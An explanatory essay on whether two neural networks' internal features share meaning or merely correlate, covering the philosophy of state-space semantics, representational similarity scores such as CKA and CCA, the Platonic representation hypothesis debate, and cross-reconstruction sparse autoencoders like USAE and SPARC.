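# Shared meaning or mere correlation between the internal representations of two neural models

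## What would it mean for two models to share meaning?

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. For each input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. When two networks receive the same inputs, their activations usually differ in length, and the numbers in them have no common order. Researchers compare these activations to find out whether training leads different networks to the same solution, whether a network resembles a brain, and whether something found inside one model also exists in another.

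Comparisons of two models often find features, which are patterns of activation that stand for some property of the input. Suppose a feature in one model and a feature in another rise and fall together over thousands of inputs. They may stand for the same property, or for different properties that usually occur together. One recent family of methods, cross-reconstruction, trains a code computed from one model to rebuild the activations of another. Its developers say that this favours shared meaning over statistical correlation. Judging that claim requires a clear account of what it would mean for two features to share a meaning.

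### Activations and latent codes

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a layer's activations as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so individual columns are a poor place to look for features. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a longer vector with few non-zero entries and then reconstructs the activation from it. The longer vector is called the latent code, and each position in it is a latent.

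Take a layer of three neurons whose activation for some image is (2.1, 0.9, 3.0), and a sparse autoencoder with six latents. For each latent the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the three numbers and replaces the result with zero if it falls below a threshold. Say the latent code comes out as (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0), with two latents active. Each latent also has a decoder direction, the vector that it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. If the decoder direction of latent 2 is (1, 0, 1) and that of latent 5 is (0, 1, 1), the rebuilt activation is

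2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3),

which misses the original by a tenth in two places. Training adjusts the weights and the decoder directions over a great many activations, so that the error stays small while few latents are active at once. Real sparse autoencoders have thousands or millions of latents.

This procedure does not refer to meaning. To learn what latent 5 stands for, a researcher looks at the inputs on which it is active and asks what they have in common, but there are usually several such things.

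### Shape and colour

Imagine 1,000 images that each show a single object. There are 490 red circles, 490 blue squares, ten red squares and ten blue circles. Model A has a latent that is active on circles of any colour, and model B has a latent that is active on red objects of any shape. Each latent is active on 500 images, 490 of which activate both, so their correlation is 0.96. Anyone who inspects the images that activate each latent will find mostly red circles in both sets, and may well give the two latents the same name.

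Shape and colour are confounded in these images. If someone replaced the images with 250 of each of the four shape-colour combinations, shape and colour would be uncorrelated, and the correlation between the two latents would drop to zero without any change in either model.

In an old and often retold story about confounds, which no published experiment supports, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed badly on new photographs. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to distinguish morning light from afternoon light.

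### Three criteria

One criterion for shared meaning is that the two features carry information about the same property. The weak version requires only that both features correlate with the property in the available data. This version is useless here, because A's circle latent correlates with redness at 0.96. The strong version requires a feature to follow its property while other properties vary. A's latent passes that test for circles but not for red. The information criterion is related to what *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls "nomic covariation", the view that a state represents whatever it covaries with as a matter of law. The phrase "as a matter of law" excludes accidents of the sample, such as the scarcity of blue circles. In practice, nobody can vary everything else. An experimenter who separates shape from colour may leave shape tied to texture or position in the frame,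 so a finding that both features track shape holds only relative to the properties that varied.

Another criterion is shared structure, meaning that matching features have the same relations to the other features in their own models. For example, "circle" in A could match "red" in B if "circle" is close to "ellipse" and far from "square", while "red" is close to "orange" and far from "blue". The strongest form of this criterion requires one mapping that pairs all the features of the two models and preserves the relations among them. It also requires that no other mapping do this equally well. This second condition fails if A has only the opposites "circle" and "square" and B has only "red" and "blue", because "circle" could then map to either color equally well.

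The remaining criterion is that the two features play the same role in what each model does. Functional role semantics, the main alternative to covariation in the philosophical literature, locates content in this role. The strong form of the criterion uses intervention, which means changing an activation inside the running model and observing the effect on its output. Turning the feature up or down should have the same effect in both models, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. Suppose A and B have both learned to sort the images into two bins, one for red circles and one for blue squares. Turning up the circle latent in A sends an image to the first bin, and so does turning up the red latent in B. The two latents play the same role on 980 of the 1,000 images, although they track different properties, but A puts a blue circle in the first bin and B puts it in the second.

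Two models may also each have a genuine circle feature but use it for unrelated purposes, one to count wheels and the other to find road signs. Klabunde and colleagues make a related distinction between similarity in activations (representational similarity) and similarity in outputs (functional similarity), and they point out that neither guarantees the other.

### The quarrel over state-space semantics

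Philosophers argued about the structure criterion long before sparse autoencoders existed. From the 1980s onwards, Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of an activation lies in its position in the space of possible activations, and that activations closer together in that space are more similar in meaning. His critics named this view state-space semantics. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. It has three dimensions to make it easy to draw, though Churchland thought the human one had at least twenty. Each dimension corresponds to a property, such as the width of the nose, and a face sits further along the dimension the more it has of that property.

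Some evidence supported the view. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention that people's judgements of similarity agree well with one another, and that people identify a word faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. A space of meanings would explain both findings. They also cite NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. When its makers grouped its internal activations by nearness, hard "c" was next to "k", and vowels were separate from consonants, although nobody had programmed those groups.

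Fodor and Lepore had made their central objection in a 1992 book. Churchland's theory counts two concepts as similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two people, or two networks, have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same for both, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. In 1999 they gave an example. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks, and the geometry doesn't determine how much our concepts of Nebraska can differ in this way and still be similar. They call similarity across spaces of different dimensions "undefined". Having the same dimensions would not be enough either, because two people can give the same dimension different weights. You might think that being well read matters for philosophers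 and hardly at all for engineers, while I think the opposite.

Laakso and Cottrell, a philosopher and a computer scientist, accepted that relations fix meaning on Churchland's view and denied that this makes comparison impossible. Two points in different spaces represent the same thing, they proposed, if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points of their own space. Nobody then has to interpret the dimensions or even count them. One gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every two activations within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. (Their fuller journal article of 2000 compares the rank order of the distances instead.)

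As a test, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four encodings of the samples to represent four "species" with different senses. Three encodings gave the light each sample reflected at twelve wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. With three units in the middle layer, networks that shared an encoding but had different random starts had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different light-based encodings had correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment, which varied the size of the middle layer, networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten units had an average correlation of 0.934 when they shared an encoding. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had a criterion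 of content similarity "of just the sort that Fodor and Lepore demanded".

The numbered encoding contained no information about light, but the list began with 115 reds, followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a network could learn the colour names from a sample's place in the list. List position and colour were confounded, much as shape and colour are in the imagined images. In the first experiment, the middle layers of these networks still correlated with those of the light-based networks, though somewhat less strongly. In the second, the correlation fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Both kinds of network had learned the same five names. The strong agreement in the study was therefore between networks with the same labels and the same or closely related inputs.

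Churchland welcomed the method in 1998 as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had changed the subject, because each dimension of a neural space is a neuron, and a position along it is that neuron's level of activity, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property that the thinker ascribes to things. They granted that a measure that matches brain states across brains of different sizes is interesting, but said that the claim that it also matches contents needs an argument, and they found none.

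They added a counterexample. Two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second also has a dimension for animacy and considers rocks livelier than turtles. The two people's concepts of a rock are hardly the same, even though they agree on three dimensions. This counts against Churchland's formulation, in which a smaller space can sit inside a larger one. It is less damaging to the distance measure, because the second person places rocks closer to animals, and a comparison that included a few animals would detect that. A comparison restricted to rocks would miss it, so what the measure can detect depends on which inputs someone chose to include.

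The complaint about neural and semantic spaces is harder to answer, as the shape-and-colour case shows. We can treat A's circle latent and B's red latent as two very small representations, each with the value 0 or 1. If we apply the 1998 method to all pairs of the 1,000 images, the distances correlate at 0.92, about the same as the 0.934 from which Laakso and Cottrell inferred a common structure. One model sorts by shape and the other by colour, but their geometry is nearly identical when the images fall into two groups.

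Calvo Garzón (2003) later argued, in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, that the measure cannot resolve the worry behind the Nebraska example, which is about individuals with different histories. The colour networks had all learned from the same samples. Networks with different training sets would probably arrange their activations differently even where they agreed in content, and the measure would then give them a lower similarity score.

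Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, stayed closer to Churchland but moved content from single points to clusters of activations. A cluster represents the task-relevant property that its inputs share and that distinguishes them from the inputs of other clusters. Two networks can then share content without equal distances, because they can have the same clusters in a different arrangement. But if every input in a cluster is a red circle, this rule does not settle whether the cluster represents red or circular. Shea ascribes content to explain how a network handles new inputs, so testing A and B on a blue circle would help distinguish the two.

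### What a correlation is worth

Two models' latents can correlate even if the models have nothing in common except the source of their inputs. If A's latent depends on an image only through its shape, and B's only through its colour, the correlation between the latents is the product of three other correlations: A's latent with shape, shape with colour, and colour with B's latent. For the two perfect latents above, that is 1 × 0.96 × 1, or 0.96. If each latent instead has a correlation of 0.9 with its own property, the product is 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.78. The correlation between shape and colour is a property of the images, so studying either model would not reveal it.

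Laakso and Cottrell expected their input encodings to differ from one another, but before training any networks they found that two of the light-based encodings correlated at nearly 1, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. Similar inputs do not fully explain their results, because the middle layers correlated only weakly with the inputs (0.23 and 0.33 on average for the two encodings in the second experiment). Training on the same five labels must explain much of the rest.

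Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare networks with brains, where no unit of the model corresponds to a particular recording channel. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) offered a way around it that also compares patterns of distance. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have since shown how this approach could lead to wrong inferences about mechanism in systems that process complex stimuli, and so to contradictory findings.

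A high correlation between two latents is still evidence that they share meaning, but it can't distinguish shared meaning from a confound that would produce such a correlation equally often. Suppose that two latents chosen in advance have a 10 per cent chance of sharing a property, a 10 per cent chance of tracking confounded properties, and an 80 per cent chance of being unrelated. Suppose also that a correlation above 0.9 appears 90 per cent of the time in each of the first two cases and 1 per cent of the time in the third. After such a correlation is observed, the probability that the latents are unrelated falls to 4 per cent, while the probabilities of shared meaning and of a confound both rise to 48 per cent.

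In the image set, only the ten red squares and the ten blue circles can change those odds. Two latents that both represented circles would agree on all twenty images, but the latents of A and B agree on none. In a score averaged over the whole set, these images have a weight of only two per cent.

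## What do similarity and co-activation scores establish?

The circle latent and the red latent are a single pair of features, but most published comparisons cover whole layers and condense two tables of activations into one number. Researchers have proposed more than thirty formulas for this and disagree about which differences between two models should count. Four of the most common formulas are simple enough to compute by hand.

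### Four scores on four images

Suppose a researcher shows a large circle, a small circle, a large square and a small square to four models with two neurons each. The activations are:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large circle | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Small circle | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, −4) | (2, −1) |
| Large square | (−2, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−2, 4) | (−2, −1) |
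| Small square | (−2, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−2, −4) | (−2, 1) |

A's first neuron tracks shape and its second tracks size. Both of B's neurons mix the two properties. C is like A but gives size four times the weight. D's second neuron is positive for large circles and small squares, so it tracks neither shape nor size alone.

The most direct comparison pairs up single neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starts. All four reached about 59 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in another whose activation correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. In the early and middle layers, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. When they allowed each neuron only one partner, some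 pairs correlated much less strongly. They guessed that one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another five, which would leave the sixth neuron without a partner.

Model B shows the same problem. A's shape neuron has a correlation of 0.89 with each of B's neurons, and A's size neuron has a correlation of 0.45 with B's second. The best one-to-one matching therefore has an average correlation of only 0.67, even though B's activations contain exactly the same information as A's.

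Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons rather than individual neurons. The analyst chooses a weighted sum of the neurons in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this with further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Half the sum of B's two neurons equals A's shape neuron, and half their difference equals A's size neuron, so the score for A and B is 1. Any reversible linear mixing of a model's neurons leaves the score unchanged. CCA's proponents consider this reasonable because the next layer of a network could undo such mixing. Klabunde and colleagues report critics' objection that the score becomes meaningless when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. With four images, any two models with three independent neurons each would score 1.

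Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. In its linear version, one takes every neuron of one model with every neuron of the other, multiplies their activations image by image, adds up the products, and squares the result. Call the total of these squares S. For A and C, the four sums are 16, 0, 0 and 16, so S is 512. The same calculation within A gives 272, and within C it gives 4,352. CKA is the first number divided by the square root of the product of the other two:

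CKA(A, C) = 512 / √(272 × 4,352) = 0.47.

The formula applies when each neuron's activations average zero, as they do here. Rotating the activations, shifting them or scaling all of them by the same factor doesn't affect CKA, but stretching them in one direction does.

Neighbour overlap, often called mutual k-nearest neighbours, depends only on which inputs lie close together. For each image, it is the share of the k nearest images in one model that are also among the k nearest in the other. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of the large circle is the small circle in A, B and D. In C it is the large square, because size affects distance more than shape does.

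| Score | A and B | A and C | A and D | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neuron correlation | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 | Reordering neurons; rescaling or shifting any of them |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Any reversible linear mixing; shifting |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; shifting |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | As for CKA, plus any distortion that preserves each input's nearest neighbours |

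C is identical to A on two of the scores and completely unlike it on another. D is a worse case because it has lost the size neuron, yet its CKA with A is still 0.94. The CKA is high because shape accounts for most of the variation in both models. D's neighbour overlap with A is perfect because each image is still closest to the other image of the same shape. A similarity of 0.94 between two layers therefore means little unless the formula is named, and even then it doesn't establish that a particular feature of one model exists in the other.

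### Counting co-fires

Latents are inactive on most inputs, which allows a simpler measure. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a cross-reconstruction method in which several models share one set of latents, so a researcher can compute the same latent from any of the models. A co-fire is an input on which a given latent is active in every model's code. A latent's co-fire proportion for one model is its number of co-fires divided by the number of inputs on which it is active in that model's code.

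The co-fire proportion needs to be compared with its chance level. Suppose there are two models, and the latent is active on a share p of all inputs when computed from the second. If the two codes are unrelated, a share p of the latent's firings in the first model will still coincide with firings in the second. A latent that is active on half of the second model's inputs therefore has a chance level of 50 per cent. For a latent that is active on 1 per cent of them, the chance level is 1 per cent, so a co-fire proportion of 50 per cent would be fifty times the chance level. With more than two models, the chance level is the product of the firing rates in all the others, so three models with rates of one half have a chance level of 25 per cent.

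A latent's co-fire proportion is also limited by how often it fires in each model. If a latent is active on 10 per cent of inputs when computed from model 1 and on 2 per cent when computed from model 2, its co-fire proportion can't exceed 20 per cent for model 1, although it may reach 100 per cent for model 2. A low proportion may therefore reflect different thresholds in two models that track the same property. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also uses a measure called firing entropy, which is highest when a latent fires equally often in all the models. A latent that fires equally often in two models but never on the same input would reach that maximum.

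### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network has learned from images and another from text. For evidence, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared how the two kinds of model arranged the pairs. Scores were higher for more capable language models.

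Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this rise is an artefact of size. One cause is layer width, the number of neurons in a layer. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows (inputs) and d columns (neurons), have an expected linear CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Activations in trained networks vary less independently than random numbers, so their chance level is usually lower, but it also rises with width. Neighbour overlap is barely affected, because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

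The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each require 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models require more. Gröger and colleagues generated synthetic models from noise and found that the maximum CKA was clearly higher with 128 layers than with two.

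Their correction is a permutation test. It shuffles the rows of one model's activations so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, then recomputes the score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores arise without any relation between the models. Roughly the 95th percentile of those scores becomes the threshold, and anything below it counts as zero. If the raw CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17. When the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffle has to be applied to all layers and the maximum recomputed. Calibrating every pair of layers separately and then picking the best still produced inflated scores.

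Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the two models' representations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how near those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is not zero, though, and they claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence.

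*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses the actual distances or similarities. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare distances directly. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and measures the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

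They then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances diverge. At a moderate setting, where a 10 per cent difference in distance cuts the weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 39 per cent of their former value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Such a weighting is bound to lower the scores somewhat, so it is more informative that the upward trend with capability flattened at both scales as the requirement grew stricter. This suggests that the models largely agree on which inputs are related, near and far, but share much less of the geometry.

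*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply that appeared within weeks, finds that on these pairs the tree overlap mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. This is partly expected because, barring ties, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One such link can serve at most two inputs, so these links make up at least half of the tree. The remaining shared links exceed chance but show no established trend with model size. The paper also reports that the trend in calibrated CKA keeps its sign if one compares middle-depth layers or last layers, and it therefore considers global convergence an open question.

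It also cites a result by Koepke and colleagues that casts doubt on the local evidence. On larger evaluation sets, the overlap between nearest neighbours falls sharply unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the set. The ten photographs nearest to a spaniel may be most of the other animals in a set of a thousand, but in a set of a million they are probably other spaniels, so the models must make much finer distinctions to agree. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is coarse.

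Capable vision and language models still agree on a rough grouping of inputs, better than chance and increasingly with scale. According to the hypothesis, they agree because images and text reflect a common reality. But a vision model that grouped photographs by stretches of blue water and a language model that grouped captions by words for boats would also agree on many neighbours. Shuffling the captions would destroy this agreement just as it would destroy an agreement about boats, so both would pass the permutation test. The test can only reject the absence of any relationship, so it can't rule out a confound.

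### What a high score guarantees

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that some similarity scores measure not only geometry but also how well linear readouts from two models agree. A linear readout is a weighted sum of neurons fitted to predict a target, which assigns one number to each input. For a given target, one fits a readout to each model, with a penalty on large weights, and measures how well the two sets of predictions align. The average of this alignment over random, mutually uncorrelated targets, suitably normalised, is exactly linear CKA. Penalising large predictions instead of large weights gives the average squared canonical correlation. A layer passes its activations to the next layer through weighted sums, so what a linear readout can extract is at least a plausible stand-in for what the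 rest of the network can use.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised sets of activations is small, the average difference between their readouts must be small. The reverse holds only if the models differ in just a few dimensions.

All of these are averages over targets, and an average can be high even when two models differ sharply on one target. Models A and D have a CKA of 0.94, yet A's second neuron is a perfect readout of size, while no weighted sum of D's neurons correlates with size at all. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets, and suggest comparing models on a fixed target when the researcher has a specific hypothesis. That seems the better choice for a question about one shared feature.

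*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) provides a broader guarantee. Usable information is how much a predictor of limited power can reduce uncertainty about a target. An activation may contain information about a property that no linear predictor can recover, and that information is not usable by linear predictors. Two models are representationally similar if predictors from the permitted family can reconstruct each model's activations from the other's. The score is the lower of the two directions' R² values, where R² is the share of variance explained. Two models are functionally similar on a task if each provides all the usable information about the task that the other does.

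Perfect representational similarity implies functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on the input. If A's activation is enough to rebuild B's without loss, any readout that works for B also works on the rebuilt version, so A supports the task too. The converse fails because two models can solve the same task while retaining different irrelevant details. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. They counted a pair as functionally similar if a connecting layer from one model into the other preserved more than 95 per cent of the accuracy. As R² approached 1, the share of functionally similar pairs approached 1, but many pairs with a low R² were functionally similar too. In simple fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the R² of a rotation with uniform scaling (the relation between the two had an R² of 0.94), so CKA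 is a fair proxy there. The experiments compared only supervised vision models with the same type of architecture, and included no transformers, the type behind current language models.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) reach a compatible conclusion with a different method in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. High alignment limits how far a model's accuracy can drop when its activations are replaced by another model's, passed through a linear layer, provided that its later layers don't greatly amplify small changes. They too find that a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee high alignment.

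A high score, once calibrated, rules out coincidence. A near-perfect score means that each model could replace the other on tasks with the same kind of inputs, but not necessarily on other tasks, because every quantity in these theorems is an average over a particular distribution of inputs.

### Identical numbers from different properties

Suppose that both circles in the four images are red and both squares are blue. Model E has the same size neuron as A, but its first neuron gives 2 for red and −2 for blue. Its activations are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the same as A's in the table. Every score between A and E is therefore 1, and latents for "circle" and "red" would have a co-fire proportion of 100 per cent. All these scores are calculated from the activations alone, and no other formula of that kind could distinguish the two models on these images, because their activations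 are identical.

The theorem on usable information is correct, and it also applies to A and E. Each model's activations determine the other's, so the two are representationally similar by definition, and they support the same tasks on images of red circles and blue squares. The theorem doesn't cover blue circles, which lie outside that distribution.

A few exceptions in the data barely change the scores. The earlier set of 1,000 images had twenty exceptions, and the correlation between A's circle latent and B's red latent was 0.96. Their canonical correlation is also 0.96, and linear CKA is the square of that, 0.92. Shuffling the images would rarely give a CKA above 0.004, so the score stays at about 0.92 after calibration. The co-fire proportion is 98 per cent, against a chance level of 50. If both models also weakly encode the object's position in the frame, which breaks the ties between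 images, the overlap of ten nearest neighbours is about 0.94, against a chance level of 0.01. Readouts of shape would be right on all 1,000 images from A and on 980 from B, a ratio of 0.98, which is above the 95 per cent threshold that Almudévar and Ortega used.

Insulla and colleagues show that CKA is a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which statisticians devised to detect whether two variables depend on each other. Features that stand for the same property depend on each other, and so do confounded features, so CKA is working correctly when it detects either. Klabunde and colleagues similarly note that two models' outputs may agree merely because the inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out differences.

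A correction by Cui and colleagues, which Gröger and colleagues mention, comes closer to addressing the problem. It uses regression to remove from CKA the part of the similarity due to the inputs themselves. Two photographs of red circles resemble each other before any network has processed them, so the correction lowers the score of models that merely preserve this resemblance. But the resemblance comes from shape and colour together. Removing it therefore lowers the score for two circle detectors, which do share a meaning, as well as for a circle detector and a red detector, which do not.

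## How does training one model's code to reconstruct another model work?

Cross-reconstruction freezes both models and trains an additional network to predict one model's activations from the other's. Similarity scores, by contrast, only describe how two fixed sets of activations relate.

The idea predates its use on sparse autoencoders. In 2011, Jiquan Ngiam and colleagues trained autoencoders on recordings of people speaking, with the sound as one input and video of the speaker's lips as the other. They blanked out the sound in a third of the training examples and the video in another third, but the network always had to rebuild both. They hoped its middle layer would represent what the sound and the lip movements had in common. Sarath Chandar and colleagues kept this arrangement in their correlational neural networks (2016). They also wanted the codes computed from the two inputs to be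 correlated, which reconstruction alone did not ensure, so they added a term rewarding that correlation to the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### USAE: one source model at a time

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to three vision models. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and ViT learned to classify labelled photographs. The method, USAE, gives each model its own encoder, which turns an activation into a latent code, and its own decoder, which contains one direction per latent. All the codes have the same 6,144 positions. The models divide each image into small patches, and each patch counts as one input.

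The activations of one model may be much larger than those of another, so USAE first rescales each model's activations to a standard mean and spread. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Pick one model at random as the source.
2. Encode a batch of its activations. The encoder keeps the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK.
3. Pass the resulting code through every model's decoder, including the source's own.
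4. Compare each rebuilt activation with the true one and add up the errors.
5. Adjust the source model's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

If A⁽ʲ⁾ is the table of model j's activations for the batch, Z the code computed from the source model, and D⁽ʲ⁾ the table of model j's decoder directions, the loss is

L = ‖A⁽¹⁾ − Z D⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖A⁽²⁾ − Z D⁽²⁾‖ + … + ‖A⁽ᴹ⁾ − Z D⁽ᴹ⁾‖.

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared errors. One of the M terms is self-reconstruction and the others are cross-reconstruction. (In the actual experiments, the USAE team used absolute errors instead of squared ones, because training went better and the latents were easier to interpret.)

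In the small autoencoder described earlier, latent 2 at strength 2 and latent 5 at strength 1 rebuilt the activation (2.1, 0.9, 3.0) as (2, 1, 3). Suppose that this activation came from the source model, and that a target model has only two neurons, with the activation (4.2, 1.0) for the same image. In the target's decoder, the direction of latent 2 is (2, 1) and that of latent 5 is (0, −1). The same code then gives

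2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, −1) = (4, 1).

The source's error is 0.14 and the target's is 0.20, so the loss for this image is 0.34. The encoder never received the target's activation, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

Choosing one source model at each training step and decoding its code into all the models is a compromise. According to *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, encoding and decoding every model at every step would take much more memory and computation, while sampling one pair of models per step made training converge slowly.

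As the paper describes step 5, a decoder changes only when its own model is the source, so it never adapts to codes from other models. An encoder changes in response to all the errors, including those in the other models' reconstructed activations. DINOv2's encoder therefore has to learn codes that SigLIP's decoder, in its current state, can convert into SigLIP's activations.

Training encourages two encoders to use the same latents for the same image, because codes from both must work with the same set of decoders. It doesn't guarantee this, because each encoder applies TopK to its own output. Latent 5, for example, can be active in one model's code and inactive in the other's.

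### SPARC: all models at once

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025; journal version 2026) removed this freedom. Its main experiments used DINOv2 and CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder received the same image, and the text encoder received a caption of it. Each of the three produced a single activation for the whole image or caption, which SPARC converted into a code with 8,192 latents, of which at most 64 could be active.

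As in USAE, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the encoders run at every step. A rule called Global TopK then adds up their outputs, latent by latent, and finds the k latents with the largest totals. Every model keeps its own values at those k latents, with negative values set to zero, and discards the rest. With four latents and k = 2, this might look as follows:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
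|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source encoder's output | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Target encoder's output | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Source's code | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Target's code | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary TopK would select latents 1 and 2 for the source's code and latents 3 and 4 for the target's, so the two codes would share no latents. Global TopK selects latents 1 and 3 for both.

The loss has a part for self-reconstruction and a part for cross-reconstruction:

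L = Σₛ E(xˢ, Dₛ(zˢ)) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(xᵗ, Dₜ(zˢ)).

Here xˢ is the activation of model s, zˢ is its code, Dₜ(zˢ) is the output of model t's decoder given that code, and E is a squared error scaled to the size of the activation. The second sum covers every ordered pair of different models. The weight λ sets how much cross-reconstruction counts. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set it to 1, because the cross-reconstruction error fell quickly up to about that value, and beyond it the self-reconstruction error kept rising for little gain. The two parts are still unbalanced at this weight, because three models give three self-reconstruction terms and six cross-reconstruction terms, and the ten models of a further experiment give ten and ninety.

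The number of decoding passes grows with the square of the number of models, whereas in USAE it grows linearly. The method still needs little compute because the activations can be computed once and stored. Training on three models took less than 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

Global TopK also lets the target's activation help choose the latents from which SPARC reconstructs it, so cross-reconstruction does not predict the target from the source alone. In the table, the source's encoder ranked latent 2 above latent 3, and latent 3 entered the source's code only because the target's output for it was large. The target's self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction use the same latents and the same decoder. They differ only in the latents' strengths, which are 1 and 4 in the target's code and 5 and 3 in the source's.

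### A variant for language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to four language models with about a billion parameters each. Language models differ in how they split text into pieces, called tokens, so the procedure lengthens each model's run of tokens until all four runs cover the same stretch of text. It then takes each model's activation at the last token.

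SharedSAE first changes the sum in Global TopK by dividing each model's outputs by their overall length before adding them. This prevents the model with the largest numbers from determining the selection for every model. Without this step, if the target's outputs in the table were ten times larger, the totals would be 15, 4, 43 and 30, and the rule would select latents 3 and 4, the same latents the target would select alone.

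The second change reduces the dependence on the target. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, so any given source makes the selection alone in one step out of eight. This prepares the network for use with a single model, when there are no other outputs to add.

SharedSAE also scales the source's encoder output to match the overall size of the target's before cross-reconstruction. This uses a little information from the target even when the source alone has selected the latents. After training, a learned constant for each model can replace the scaling. The loss averages the self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction errors separately, so a λ of 1 gives them equal weight.

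### What the shared code leaves separate

In all three methods, a latent has one position in the code but a separate decoder direction for each model. For example, latent 279 in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' work responds to cats in all three of their models. Its direction for DINOv2 is a list of 1,024 numbers, and its directions for the two CLIP encoders are lists of 768. No term in the loss compares these directions.

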